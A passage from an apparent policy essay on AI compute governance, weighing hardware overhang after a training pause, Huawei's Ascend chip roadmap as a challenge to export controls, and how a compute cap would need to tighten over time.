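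*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that a realistic pause wouldn't restrict hardware, because GPUs have so many other uses. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, as the essay assumes, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 1.49x a year, it would buy 54 times as much. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but the essay argues that politicians probably wouldn't manage an orderly schedule, and that the hardware available for legal training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

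A commenter on another post, *Against argument from overhang risk*, estimated a much larger jump of about 32,000x. Three years of better chips would contribute a factor of 64, equally fast algorithmic progress another 64, and bigger budgets 8. This estimate is too high if the pause only bans runs above today's size, because developers would keep putting better algorithms into legal models every year. Most algorithmic progress would then arrive during the pause, and only the part that depends on scale would have to wait. The factor of 64 for chips is also very high, since growth of 1.49x a year gives 3.3x over three years.

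The post itself offers a counterargument, that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives progress. Chipmakers would invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. When the pause ended, developers would have to rebuild several inputs, some of which depend on one another, so using up the backlog might take nearly as long as ordinary progress.

There are few historical examples of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a trend that an outside event interrupted and that then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to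 the old trend. The paper also notes that governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA, they replaced it with strict guidelines.

The survey is reassuring about technology in general, but a reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by a lack of research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by a lack of compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The argument about demand has also weakened since 2023, at least for a ban on only the largest training runs, because laboratories would still want enormous numbers of chips for experiments and for serving customers. A ban on most AI research and use would reduce demand much more and so leave a smaller backlog.

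Overhang is thus a good reason to avoid a ban on large runs that ends on a fixed date, but a poor objection to chip restrictions in general. Even the ban could end without a jump if the ceiling rose gradually, as AI Impacts suggests. If the ceiling in the example rose 5x a year, as frontier runs do now, and the laboratory's chips kept growing 2.5x a year, the ceiling would catch up with the chips after four years. The government would have to keep to its schedule for those four years while laboratories had chips ready for larger runs.

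### Chips from factories the controls don't reach

An export control also weakens if the restricted country learns to make the chips itself. In September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch of its next flagship AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, which is three quarters ahead of schedule according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei plans further generations for 2028 and 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

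A launch date is weak evidence of how many chips a company can make, though. Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). According to Inc. Russia, the company has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage, but did not give details of its production limits. Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but it gave no sales figures (Kiến Thức, *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*). Nvidia's sales there are small in any case.

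The best available figure is Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Doubling the power of each chip every year would not close that gap, because worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing 2.5x a year. If Huawei also made 2.5 times as many chips each year, its output would grow 5x a year. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5x a year, Huawei would go from 4% of Nvidia's output to 20% in 2.3 years and match it in 4.6.

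Few forecasts are that optimistic. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the compute gap between the US and China was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was much less sure about later years. Morgan Stanley, as quoted by Inc. Russia, expects the Chinese market for AI computing power to reach up to $96 billion by 2030, which is less than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them, but dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) cites an analyst who noted that the company's newly announced 4,096-chip system looks smaller than the one it outlined earlier.

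Chip-making equipment is probably the hardest thing to replace. Chinese chipmakers cannot get the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced factories use to print circuits, so they depend on an older generation. Huawei is trying to get around this with a chip design method it calls LogicFolding, and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to Kiến Thức. AI chips also need fast memory, which Huawei has begun to design for itself.

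Huawei can weaken the controls without matching Nvidia. If a Chinese laboratory serves users on Huawei chips, it can use more of its Nvidia chips for training.

People disagree about whether the controls sped up China's chip industry. Those who think they did argue that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips and more factories. This probably matters in the long run, but in 2026 Huawei had more customers than it could supply, so extra demand can't have raised its output much that year. Controls on chip-making equipment slow the industry by limiting what Huawei and its suppliers can produce. Beijing also protects Huawei with its own limits on H200 imports, whatever the US does. Nobody knows how much China would have invested in chips without any controls, so researchers can't settle the dispute.

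### What a lasting restriction would need

An export control meant only to keep a rival behind can keep working for a long time without changing. CNAS calculated that a fixed limit on chip quality becomes harsher each year, because the chips above the limit keep improving. By 2027, a developer confined to older chips would pay about ten times as much for the same training. But the control works this way only if the government leaves the limit where it is, and the US has since agreed to sell China the much faster H200. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory must also hold for as long as the controls on chips do.

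Preventing anyone from gaining a particular AI ability is harder. Limits on chip production would prevent a sudden jump, but they would have to cover Chinese factories as well as those that supply Nvidia. The amount of compute needed for the ability also falls over time, and governments would want to slow that decline. CNAS recommends combining limits on compute with rules for the models themselves, such as export controls on some trained models. If leading companies kept their strongest models from the public and stopped publishing their methods, followers would have less to copy. Outside researchers, including those who work on safety, would also have less to study.

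The cap would eventually have to tighten. In the example, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could stay unchanged for 6.3 years while the compute needed fell 3x a year from 10²⁷ FLOP. After that, the cap would have to fall at the same rate. Five years later it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 35% of peak speed could perform in four and a half months. After another five years, the same chip could reach the cap in 14 hours. If the cap halved the rate of software progress, the tightening could begin six years later than otherwise and go half as fast, but inspectors would still eventually have to monitor single chips in universities and small companies.
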